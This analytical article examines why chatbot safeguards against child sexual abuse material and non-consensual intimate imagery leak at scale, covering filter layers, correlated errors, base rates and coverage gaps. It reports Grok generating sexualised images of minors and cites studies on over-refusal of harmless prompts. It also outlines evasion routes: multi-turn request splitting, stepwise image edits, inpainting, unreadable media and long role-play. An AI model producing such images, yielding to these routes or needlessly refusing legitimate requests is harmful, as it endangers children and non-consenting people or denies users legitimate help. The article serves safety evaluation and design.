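# Why general chatbots' safeguards against sexual exploitation fail at scale

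## What the protections are and how they are supposed to work

A general chatbot is an AI assistant that a company offers to the public for many purposes. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, which is made by xAI (now called SpaceXSI) and also runs inside the social network X. Many of these assistants can also make pictures and video, and alter photographs that users upload. Their developers forbid sexual content about children and sexual images of real people who have not agreed to them, and use training, automatic filters and human reviewers to enforce these rules. Even so, around New Year 2026 Grok published sexualised images of minors on X, apparently in breach of xAI's own policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026).

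### Two prohibitions

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) shows the sexual abuse or sexualisation of someone under 18. The term includes AI-generated material where the law covers it. Non-consensual intimate imagery means nude or sexualised images of a real person, made or shared without their consent. When people make these images with a chatbot, they usually start from an ordinary photograph of someone fully dressed.

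Developers prohibit CSAM absolutely because no permission could make it acceptable. A child cannot consent, and neither a fictional frame nor an artistic purpose changes the rule. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possession is a crime in most of the world and that every viewing harms the child again.

The same intimate image of an adult can be harmless or abusive depending on whether the person in it agreed, and the image alone doesn't show that. A developer can avoid having to judge consent by banning all sexual imagery. Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content. In a letter to US senators, OpenAI's policy head Park (2024) cited a similar ban on erotic content across all the company's tools. By contrast, a new version of Grok's image and video tool, released in July 2025, had a "spicy" mode that removed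 protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*.

Permitting adult nudity makes the filter's job harder, because it then has to get the age right and determine whether the person is real. Under a blanket ban on nudity, a filter that misclassifies a 16-year-old as an adult still blocks the picture.

### What three developers promise

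OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", along with sexualising children and underage sexual roleplay. They also prohibit "non-consensual intimate content" and, under a separate heading, using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. It defines a child as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", extends the ban on sexualising minors to fiction and roleplay, and prohibits both non-consensual intimate imagery and tools designed to produce it. The earlier *Usage Policy* (2024) did not name such imagery, though it already banned sexually explicit content in general.

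Grok's rules have changed the most. In the policy that took effect in January 2025, xAI (2025) forbade the sexualisation of children and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", but did not mention undressing. The version in force since August 2026, from SpaceXSI (2026), forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context. The newer wording covers a picture of a real woman edited into very little clothing, which someone could have argued was not pornographic under the earlier policy.

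All of these rules apply to users, and the companies promise less about what they will do themselves. All three commit to reporting CSAM, and OpenAI and SpaceXSI specify that they report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that runs the national reporting hotline. Anthropic mentions real-time safeguards that "may block or limit certain outputs", and each company reserves the right to suspend accounts. None of the three policies commits its developer to stopping any particular share of forbidden requests.

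### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photograph of a clothed woman and asks for a sexualised version. The written policy forbids this. The policy may deter a user who has read it, and it gives the company grounds to close the account afterwards, but it does not otherwise affect the request.

The model will, however, have received system instructions, which is text that the developer places before every conversation and that the model processes together with the user's words. A developer can use these instructions to tell the model to decline sexualised edits, and can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model. The model usually follows them, but not always. They also contain no facts about this photograph, such as who the woman is or whether she agreed.

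The next protection is the input filter, which is separate from the model that makes the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's safety document for its current image tool, describes two stages. A language model first compares the request with policy and can refuse it. A monitoring model then examines the text and images before they enter the image generator. The photograph is innocent on its own, and the words may be too, but the combination can break the rules, so OpenAI lists a combined analysis of image and prompt, meant to catch malicious edits. An input filter cannot examine the finished picture, which does not exist yet, and a vaguely worded request may produce something that nobody would have predicted from the words.

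Most of these filters are classifiers, models that score content for how likely it is to break a rule. The developer picks the score at which the filter blocks. Lowering this threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of forbidden items that get through) but increases the false-alarm rate (the share of permitted items wrongly flagged), and raising it does the reverse. Developers can set different thresholds for different kinds of content. Park told the senators that when OpenAI opened its video tool Sora to more users in December 2024, the company applied much stricter thresholds whenever a classifier judged the subject of a video to be under 18.

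If the request passes, it reaches the model, which safety training has taught to decline forbidden requests or answer with something harmless instead. The model works from the whole conversation, so it can detect an intention that no single message reveals. This training can greatly reduce violations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares two modes of the previous image tool on prompts that the company wrote to provoke violations. In the instant mode, 22.0% of the generated images broke policy before any filtering. In the "thinking" mode, where OpenAI had trained the model to turn such requests into safe ones, the figure was 6.7%. But a trained refusal depends on what the user tells the model. A user can lie about a person's age or claim to be the person in a photograph, and the model cannot independently check.

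The output filter then checks the finished image before the user receives it. For Sora 2 videos, OpenAI runs its safety models on the frames, the audio transcript and a written description of the scene. The output filter is the only check before delivery that examines the result itself, so it can catch a harmful image produced by an innocent-looking request. But it has no evidence of consent, and it can only estimate age from appearance.

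In OpenAI's test of the instant mode of Images 2.0, the image check caught 598 of 685 images that broke policy, and the prompt check caught 529. Together they stopped 658 and let 27 through. The image check alone would have let through 87, and the prompt check alone 156. The 27 in 685 is not the miss rate for sexual images in everyday use, because the test also covered violence, hate and other categories, and every prompt was meant to provoke a violation.

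Hash matching is usually mentioned alongside these filters, but it detects only known abuse images. Typically when an image is uploaded, the software reduces it to a digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of those known images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, explains that the match survives resizing and compression. OpenAI also checked uploads against the list from Take It Down, an NCMEC service for people with sexual images of themselves as minors in circulation. Park noted, however, that some customers could qualify for an exemption from scanning.

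Hash matching can stop a user who uploads known abuse material, and NCMEC's list of AI-generated CSAM can stop such images from circulating again once somebody has found and recorded them. Neither helps the woman in the holiday photograph, because her picture is on no list and the edited version would be a new image with a new fingerprint. The developer can rely only on classifiers to stop new images.

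Until recently the public knew very little about how well those classifiers work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced its own in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and offered it free to vetted organisations. The company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would mean far fewer false alarms, but the estimate doesn't show how much abuse both tools miss. At fal, one of the companies that tried the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, so people still have much to review.

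Monitoring is the last layer, and it works after the fact. Because it covers a longer period than the other layers, staff can connect repeated attempts by one account or recognise a banned user who has returned under another name. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) commits the company to reporting every instance of CSAM, including requests for it, to NCMEC and banning the accounts immediately. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* notes that US law requires platforms to report apparent CSAM once they have actual knowledge of it. OpenAI has since added a milder response for users who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. They receive a warning and an offer of help, and lose access for 24 hours. If they persist, OpenAI may close their accounts or report them to the authorities.

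Monitoring can miss the same requests as the earlier layers because it depends on them. At OpenAI, human experts review a conversation only when a classifier has flagged it. This protects users' privacy and spares reviewers from reading every conversation, but if no classifier recognises a certain kind of request, reviewers are unlikely to see it unless someone outside the company complains.

### Where the layers differ

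The path above roughly describes ChatGPT's own image tool. The same model may also be available through other routes, such as the developer interface that other companies use to build their products, and the checks there may differ. OpenAI gives those companies a free moderation tool with a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category covers only text, and OpenAI warns that the tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. A company that relied on it alone would have a rule against abusive images but no filter for them. Anthropic monitors its developer interface but makes the companies that build on it responsible for adding their own safeguards.

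Two protections take effect before a user types anything. One is to remove abuse material from the training data, which OpenAI does so that the model does not learn to produce it. The other is to leave out the ability to generate realistic images or video. Claude produces no photorealistic images or video, and in a 2025 progress report, when Claude produced no images of any kind, Anthropic called it incapable of generating image-based CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. Leaving out the ability gives a stronger guarantee than any filter can, but it does not cover text, and a developer that wants to sell an image tool cannot use this protection.

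### Slips and systematic failures

OpenAI concedes that even the most advanced systems "aren't foolproof", so it is hard to tell from a single forbidden image why it got through. It may be a rare slip, in which a request of a kind the safeguards normally stop fell on the wrong side of a threshold. A systematic failure recurs for the same kind of request because of how the developer built or ran the product. The clearest example is a coverage gap, a kind of forbidden request that no safeguard was built to recognise. Repeating the request is a practical way to distinguish a slip from a systematic failure. One success in twenty requests of the same kind looks like a slip, while fifteen would suggest a systematic failure.

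An overall success rate can hide a systematic failure. OpenAI (2026) released its new classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a model was trained and how it performs. Rodriguez and colleagues found in the card's results by racial group that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. If the test images resemble real cases, the classifier is considerably more likely to miss abuse of Black children. The makers of competing classifiers publish no such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether those classifiers do better.

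Five explanations could account for forbidden images appearing in large numbers, and more than one may hold for the same product.

1. Small error rates at high volume: the safeguards work about as well as their designers intended, but across millions of requests even a tiny miss rate adds up to many images.
2. Determined misuse: some users set out to defeat the safeguards and keep trying, or return under new accounts after a ban, until something gets through.
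3. Missing or narrow safeguards: the developer's written rule covers more than its training and filters do, as with a moderation category that checks text but not pictures.
4. Deliberate permissiveness: the developer chooses to allow more than its rivals, which is how Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described the positioning of Grok.
5. Inability to test or to see: the developer cannot try out the abuse before release or cannot detect it afterwards, partly because, as OpenAI complains, US law forbids red-teaming (deliberately testing a system for forbidden behaviour) with CSAM, even simulated.

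## What arithmetic predicts when millions of requests are checked

Small error rates at high volume is the only one of the five explanations that anyone can test with a calculator. The numbers in this example are invented, and readers can substitute their own. If a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and one in 1,000 is abusive, it receives 10,000 abusive requests a day.

### Three checks in a row

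Every request passes an input filter that misses 5% of abusive requests, then the model's trained refusal, which misses 10%, and then an output filter, which also misses 10%. The input filter lets through 500 of the 10,000. The model refuses all but 50 of those, and the output filter stops all but 5. Write N for the number of requests, r for the base rate (the share of requests that are abusive) and m for the miss rate of each check:

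N × r × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ = 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 5 a day

Together the checks stop 99.95% of the abuse, although none stops more than 95% on its own. Engineers call this defence in depth and often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, each covering the holes in the others. In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026) applies this picture to detecting child abuse images. Sexton is technology chief of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such images from the internet.

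The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by the next more likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, they all fail one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. For the chatbot, complete overlap would let through 500 abusive requests every day, as many as the input filter misses on its own.

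Real products probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that each later check catches only half of the abusive requests that reach it:

N × r × m₁ × ½ × ½ = 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 125 a day

That is 25 times the earlier figure, even if each check is as accurate as before. The model may still refuse 90% of all abusive requests when the developer tests it alone, but it does worse on the 500 that the input filter missed because those are harder. A developer that measured each check separately and multiplied the results would predict 5 failures a day when the actual number is 125.

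For two checks there is an exact formula, which Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives in a proposal for layered AI safeguards. The share of abusive requests that both checks miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if two equally accurate checks always miss the same requests. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of about 0.31 is enough to raise the number that passes both checks from 50 a day to 250.

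### Why checks miss the same requests

Some inputs are hard for everyone. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests in 1984 on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Several students had made the same mistake, such as forgetting one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

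AI classifiers have more in common than those students did, because developers often train them on similar data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that safety classifiers from several families had learned the same misleading cue, and traces it to a lopsided pattern in how developers build training sets. Language models in general tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so replacing each check with a more accurate one may make the checks less independent.

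Shared definitions have a similar effect. xAI's 2025 policy, for example, did not mention undressing. If a developer labels its training examples according to a policy like that, every classifier trained on those labels will tend to allow edits that undress people, no matter how many classifiers there are.

Checks that work in different ways share fewer errors. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several checks on 560 harmful actions by AI agents. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time. They both missed 5.2%, so the second judge caught only about half of what the first had missed. One of those judges paired with a fixed list of text rules missed 1.3%, almost exactly what multiplying their separate miss rates predicts. Some chatbot users will try to evade the checks,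 which nobody in the study did.

OpenAI's test of its Images 2.0 tool allows the same comparison for a real image product. If the two checks made errors independently, about 20 of the 685 forbidden images would have passed both, and 27 did. By this measure, the checks' errors are close to independent, at least on the kinds of request OpenAI tested.

### How many flags are right

Developers could reduce these misses by flagging more requests, but flags are often wrong when abuse is rare. If 10,000 of 10 million requests are abusive, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of permitted requests will flag 9,000 abusive requests and 9,990 permitted ones. Fewer than half of its flags will be correct.

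With c for the share of abuse that the filter catches and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

c × r ÷ (c × r + f × (1 − r))

*PhreshPhish* (2025), a study of phishing websites, sets out the same formula for its own detectors. The result depends heavily on the base rate, as the same filter shows at four different ones:

| Base rate | Abusive requests a day | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
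|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gets the same 47% for a hypothetical defence against fraudulent video and voice calls. A laboratory test can easily hide the problem. If half the items in a test set were abusive, 99.9% of the flags from the filter in the table would be correct. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety tool, therefore recalculates its results for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

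For at least half of the flags to be right, c ÷ f must be at least (1 − r) ÷ r. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) derives this rule for tools that predict violent crime. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the filter must be at least 999 times as likely to flag an abusive request as a permitted one. The filter in the example is 900 times as likely, so slightly fewer than half of its flags are right. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have to be 99,999 times as likely, so it could wrongly flag no more than about one permitted request in 111,000.

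People who argue about scanning for abuse images often have different false-alarm rates in mind. Nearly 500 researchers warned in an open letter that scanning across hundreds of millions of users would produce too many false alarms and miss too many abuse images, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. In response to an earlier letter, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection wrote in *EU academic letter response* that critics had predicted the same of PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, and that the flood of false positives "has never materialized".

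Both positions can be right, because hash matching against known images produces far fewer false alarms than judging new ones. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports false-alarm rates of 5% to 7% for research classifiers that German prosecutors tried on seized material. At 5%, the chatbot's filter would wrongly flag about 500,000 requests a day. The prosecutors' classifiers were tuned to miss as little as possible, which makes sense for a seized hard drive but not for all of a chatbot's traffic. A chatbot developer can't rely on hash matching instead, because nearly all the abusive material a chatbot might generate is new.

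### What this does to thresholds and reviewers

A developer can lower the threshold so that the filter catches 99% of abusive requests but wrongly flags, say, 1% of permitted ones. The filter then catches 900 more abusive requests a day and wrongly flags about 90,000 more permitted ones, or 100 for every extra catch. If the developer instead raises the threshold so that the filter catches 70% of abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.01% of permitted ones, 7,000 of about 8,000 flags are correct, but the filter misses 3,000 abusive requests a day instead of 1,000.

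The best threshold for flagging content depends on what follows a flag. A developer might accept many wrongly blocked pictures, which are an annoyance, but a wrongful ban or report to the authorities can do a person serious harm. It is therefore reasonable to block at a low threshold, and to ban or report only at a high one or after a person has reviewed the case. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms (2022)* describes how large platforms usually assume that every automated detector produces some false positives and add about three further steps after it. The *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, covers hash matching for intimate images and ties the amount of human review to how far a provider can trust its tool.

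Reviewers are expensive, and they make mistakes too. If one person can judge 500 flags a day, the example needs 38 people. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it needs about 20, who would find at most 90 abusive requests and would probably miss some of those. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. If chatbot reviewers missed 30%, they would overlook 27 of the 90 abusive requests.

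Even a correct flag can take up a person's time without identifying an offender. Wilde writes that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024, because somebody had hijacked the suspects' accounts to post abuse material. A prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it.

Checking only the riskiest moments can help because, as Ho and colleagues point out, it raises the base rate. Suppose that 1 million of the chatbot's 10 million requests involve an uploaded photograph of a person, and that these include 9,000 of the 10,000 abusive requests. A filter that checked only the requests with photographs would make 8,100 correct flags and 991 wrong ones, so 89% of its flags would be correct. But it would not check the other 1,000 abusive requests.

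### Requests that no check recognises

Those 1,000 requests fall into a coverage gap. A check's error rate measures only how often it fails on the kinds of request it was built to recognise, so improving its accuracy on those kinds does not close the gap.

Return to the three checks with independent errors, and suppose that a fifth of abusive requests are of a kind that none of them recognises. All 2,000 of these pass. The other 8,000 meet working checks, which let through 4. With g for the share of abuse in the gap, the daily number is

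N × r × (g + (1 − g) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃) = 10,000 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0005) = 2,004

Halving the miss rate of every check would reduce the total from 2,004 to about 2,000, while halving the gap instead would reduce it to about 1,000. Eslamimehr uses the same expression as an upper bound for safeguards with a common cause of failure, and concludes that no improvement to the individual checks can guarantee a result below g.

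*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two classifiers that read only text. They blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but none when the same requests were sent in a medium they could not read. A classifier that could read both media blocked 99 in each case. The text classifiers also flagged no harmless requests in the unread medium, whereas a merely inaccurate classifier would be expected to flag some harmful and some harmless requests.

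A developer can easily overlook a kind of abuse that its checks miss, because its tests may omit it too. If they do, every check will still score its usual 90% or 95%. Wilde argues that this problem can't be solved for previously unseen abuse material, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of it. That seems too strong for a chatbot, whose developer can have people review a random sample of requests, flagged or not, and count the abusive ones that the checks missed. But the sample has to be large when abuse is rare. If 1 in 1,000 requests is abusive, reviewers would have to read 100,000 requests to find about 100 abusive ones, and users would lose some privacy.

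Even then, a sample provides little information about kinds of abuse it doesn't contain. Wilde cites work by the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who showed that a sample can be used to estimate what share of the whole falls into unseen categories, but not what those categories are. Their estimate also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same, but people who want forbidden images change what they ask for.

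### Telling leakage from mass failure

At this volume, any filter that sometimes misses will let some forbidden images through, even in a well-run product. But ordinary error rates do not easily produce them in bulk. If the checks missed 125 in every 10,000 abusive requests, users would have to send 800,000 such requests a day, or 8% of all traffic, to get 10,000 forbidden images. If the checks' errors were independent of one another, fewer requests would get through, and users would have to send 20 million a day, twice the chatbot's entire traffic.

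A count of published images, such as researchers' later counts for Grok, is therefore not enough to identify the cause. It could reflect a surge in abusive requests that the checks mostly stopped, or a modest number that they mostly let through. To tell which, an investigator needs to know how many abusive requests users made and what share succeeded.

Small tests often miss ordinary leakage. If errors are independent, a developer that tried 1,000 abusive prompts before release would have a 61% chance of seeing no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns about this problem and proposes a way to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. A coverage gap is much easier to find for anyone who thinks to try the right kind of request. At the leakage rate of 125 in 10,000, only about one test in forty would produce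 two or more successes in twenty separate attempts, whereas in a gap nearly all twenty would succeed.

The developer can also lower a threshold and see which misses remain. Ordinary misses become rarer, because many of them had scored just below the old threshold. Requests in a gap keep getting through, because they score no higher than harmless requests. Neither observation shows whether the developer overlooked that kind of request or chose to allow it.

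## Experiments on trained refusals and filters

The calculations above used invented miss rates. Researchers have measured real ones, but rarely on abuse images, because almost nobody may lawfully hold them or train a model on them. They usually measure performance on related tasks instead, such as refusing hate speech or detecting children in ordinary photographs.

### How a model learns to refuse

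In safety training, the developer first collects requests and pairs each one with the answer it wants, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people also compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces many of those comparisons with judgements by a model that applies written principles.

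The model learns to refuse from examples of refused and answered requests, not from a rule it could look up. It applies the patterns it learned to requests for which nobody wrote an example, so its refusals tend to be dependable when a request resembles the examples and less dependable when it doesn't. For child abuse, the examples are a weak point. In *Position: Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note that existing methods rely on prompts similar to those the model will later meet. They add that the prompts testers write may not resemble what offenders type.

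Safeguards can be very uneven across subjects. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that take images and text. For every model, more than 65% of the harmful requests about financial advice succeeded, whereas all the models seemed robust on animal abuse. A good refusal score on one subject is therefore poor evidence about another, which limits what we can learn about sexual images from a study of hate speech.

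### Age, consent and requests in pieces

Better generalisation would not solve everything, because both prohibitions depend on facts that a request may leave out. A story may never give a character's age, and a photograph does not show consent. Suppose 100 requests to edit a picture look identical to the model, and in 30 of them the person pictured has not agreed. A model that complies makes 30 forbidden edits, and one that refuses turns away 70 people who had permission. More training can't help because nothing in the input separates the two groups, so the developer has to decide which error to accept.

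It can be just as unclear whether a picture shows a real person. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out that existing guidance does not specify how closely a generated image must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable. People's judgements of likeness also differ from software's similarity scores.

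*SafeMT* suggests that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts over several turns of conversation. Image tools are especially exposed to this because people normally edit pictures in stages, and incremental edits also turned up in real use of Grok. According to Mai and colleagues, earlier research found that tools for repainting part of an image can also restore a model's ability to produce nudity after developers thought they had removed it. A developer that has tested only pictures made from scratch therefore can't assume that its editing tool is equally safe.

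Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models with a simulated user who persisted after a refusal. The researchers sampled 50 conversations at a time to a depth of 101 turns, using 50 random seeds for each model and prompt. Nearly all the answers were safe at first, but only about 45% were by the eleventh turn, which is an ordinary length for a role-play, though few people would persist for a hundred. If the model had responded only to the latest message, its answers should have become safer later on, when more of the simulated user's messages were harmless. They did not, so the earlier exchange apparently still affected them, although the experiment does not establish that it was the only cause.

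*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) similarly found that answers often got worse when a simulated child asked follow-up questions, even from models that had scored well on single questions.

Role-play probably adds to the effect. A model learns from many examples to stay in character and from others to refuse sexual content about minors, and a forbidden request deep into a story resembles both kinds of example. *SafeMT* similarly hypothesizes that a model which has given detailed, cooperative answers tends to keep doing so. A developer's instructions to welcome adult content may also make the model more compliant in general, including when someone's age is unclear.

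### The pressure against needless refusals

A developer could reduce harmful answers by refusing more requests, but this could also block legitimate ones. A parent asking about a toddler's rash, or a survivor writing about childhood abuse, may use the same words as someone making a forbidden request. Researchers call needless refusals over-refusal, and developers have a commercial reason to avoid them.

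Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They collected more than 7.1 million answers to prompts from four existing test sets, and used two AI judges to sort them into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. On one of the test sets, five of the models performed as follows:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
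|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.032) with the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely. Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely, while Qwen did well on both counts. So a chatbot that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe. Many needless refusals seemed to come from surface cues. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to answer a message expressing pride in being Jewish.

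A developer that relaxes its own model's refusals may still see more violations. Comparisons between different companies' models can hide this trade-off because they mix good training with bad. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no overall relationship between over-refusal and violations in 72 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. But among models with consistently few violations, the more cautious versions within a family tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

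The percentages in the table are also less precise than they look. The two AI judges largely agreed on which refusals were needless but often disagreed on which answers were harmful. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with sexual images, and the researchers tested the models without the filters that a commercial chatbot would have.

Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, tested conditions closer to those of an image tool. They placed written instructions inside images and asked 18 models to describe each image. The harmful instructions covered twelve categories, including child sexual exploitation. Ideally, a model would describe the picture and warn about the text without repeating its details. The best performer, GPT-5-Nano, did so in 12.9% of cases. Most models either refused outright or described everything. Describing everything is less serious than obeying the harmful instruction,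 but it still repeats it.

In this test, GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful images, while GPT-5, from the same company, refused 2.8%. Such jumps are not inevitable, since Al Hasan and Biswas had found that the Llama and Qwen families kept their tendencies from one generation to the next. But a developer that changes models can't rely on its tests of the old one.

### Word lists and classifiers

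The simplest filter is a list of words. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* suggests that companies building on its models consider blocking keywords and web addresses related to CSAM. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) compiled lists of up to 556 English terms to find pictures of children through their captions. Software that searched for these terms even inside other words flagged "celebration" because it contains "brat". Matching only whole words prevents that mistake, but a list of English words is of little use in other languages, and no list can find a child whom the caption does not mention. Even DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that interpreted the captions, found only 58.8% of the pictures with children in one of two test sets.

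Classifiers can examine the picture itself. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) explains that some early nudity detectors looked for skin-coloured pixels, which made them sensitive to lighting and skin colour. Newer ones learn from labelled images but have their own biases, such as more false alarms on women's bodies, and different classifiers disagree about borderline pictures.

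OpenAI's new CSAM classifier has a lower detection rate for Black children, but this difference does not measure the effect of skin tone itself because, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, US racial categories do not describe physical appearance. They also expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently. The company SafetyKit found that OpenAI's classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, according to Newsroom America. This rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

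Some newer filters work directly from a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one such model, which lets a developer change the rule without collecting new examples. According to the report, a dedicated classifier may do better on complex risks, and the policy-reading model takes too much time and computing power to check everything. For its own products, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what a similar model, called Safety Reasoner, examines. A request that those classifiers miss does not reach Safety Reasoner.

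### Estimating age

Age-estimation software usually finds the faces in a picture and calculates a likely age for each one, based on photographs of people whose ages its makers knew. Creţu and colleagues counted a picture as showing a child if the youngest estimated age was under 18. They compared more than 20 methods, including face-based estimators, caption readers and general models that answer questions about an image. These were the most sensitive methods of each type, checked against human labels:

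| Test set | Information used | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, about 10,000 images | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face, about 2,000 images | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The method that found the most children missed 6% of them and wrongly flagged more than a third of the other pictures. A concurrent study by Caetano and others reported 99% for a similar approach. But its test may have been easier, because it did not count drawings of children and considered only child images whose captions contained certain words, such as "family".

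A chatbot's output filter has to detect sexual content as well as age. Suppose that a developer uses two separate detectors and blocks a picture only if both flag it. If the age detector catches 87.9% and the nudity detector catches 95% (an invented figure), and their errors are independent, the pair catches

0.879 × 0.95 = 83.5%

Adding a second detector makes the filter miss more if both detectors must flag an image before it is blocked, although additional checks help when any one of them can block a request. A developer can avoid the extra misses by training one classifier on the whole image, or by blocking all nudity regardless of age.

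Mistakes about age are hardest to avoid around 18, because a 17-year-old can look just like a 19-year-old. A developer that permits adult nudity can add a safety margin, for instance by treating anyone whose estimated age is under 25 as a minor. The filter will then miss fewer minors but block more young adults. Creţu and colleagues tested pictures collected from the web, so their figures may not hold for the generated pictures that a chatbot's output filter assesses.

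### Matching known images

Hash matching checks whether a picture is a copy of one already confirmed as abuse, so it does not require an estimate of age. A cryptographic hash changes completely after the smallest alteration and therefore finds only exact duplicates. Perceptual hashes, such as PhotoDNA, are designed to be similar for pictures that look alike. The software reports a match if the difference between two hashes is below a chosen limit. A strict limit misses altered copies, and a loose one starts to match unrelated pictures.

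The fingerprint records only the visual layout of a particular picture, so a newly generated image normally has no match on the list, even if it shows the same subject as a listed image. The exception would be a near-exact copy of a training image, but these seem to be rare. Mai and colleagues cite a study that examined 350,000 of the most-duplicated training images and found only 109 near copies. For new images, OpenAI uses Thorn's Safer classifier alongside blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

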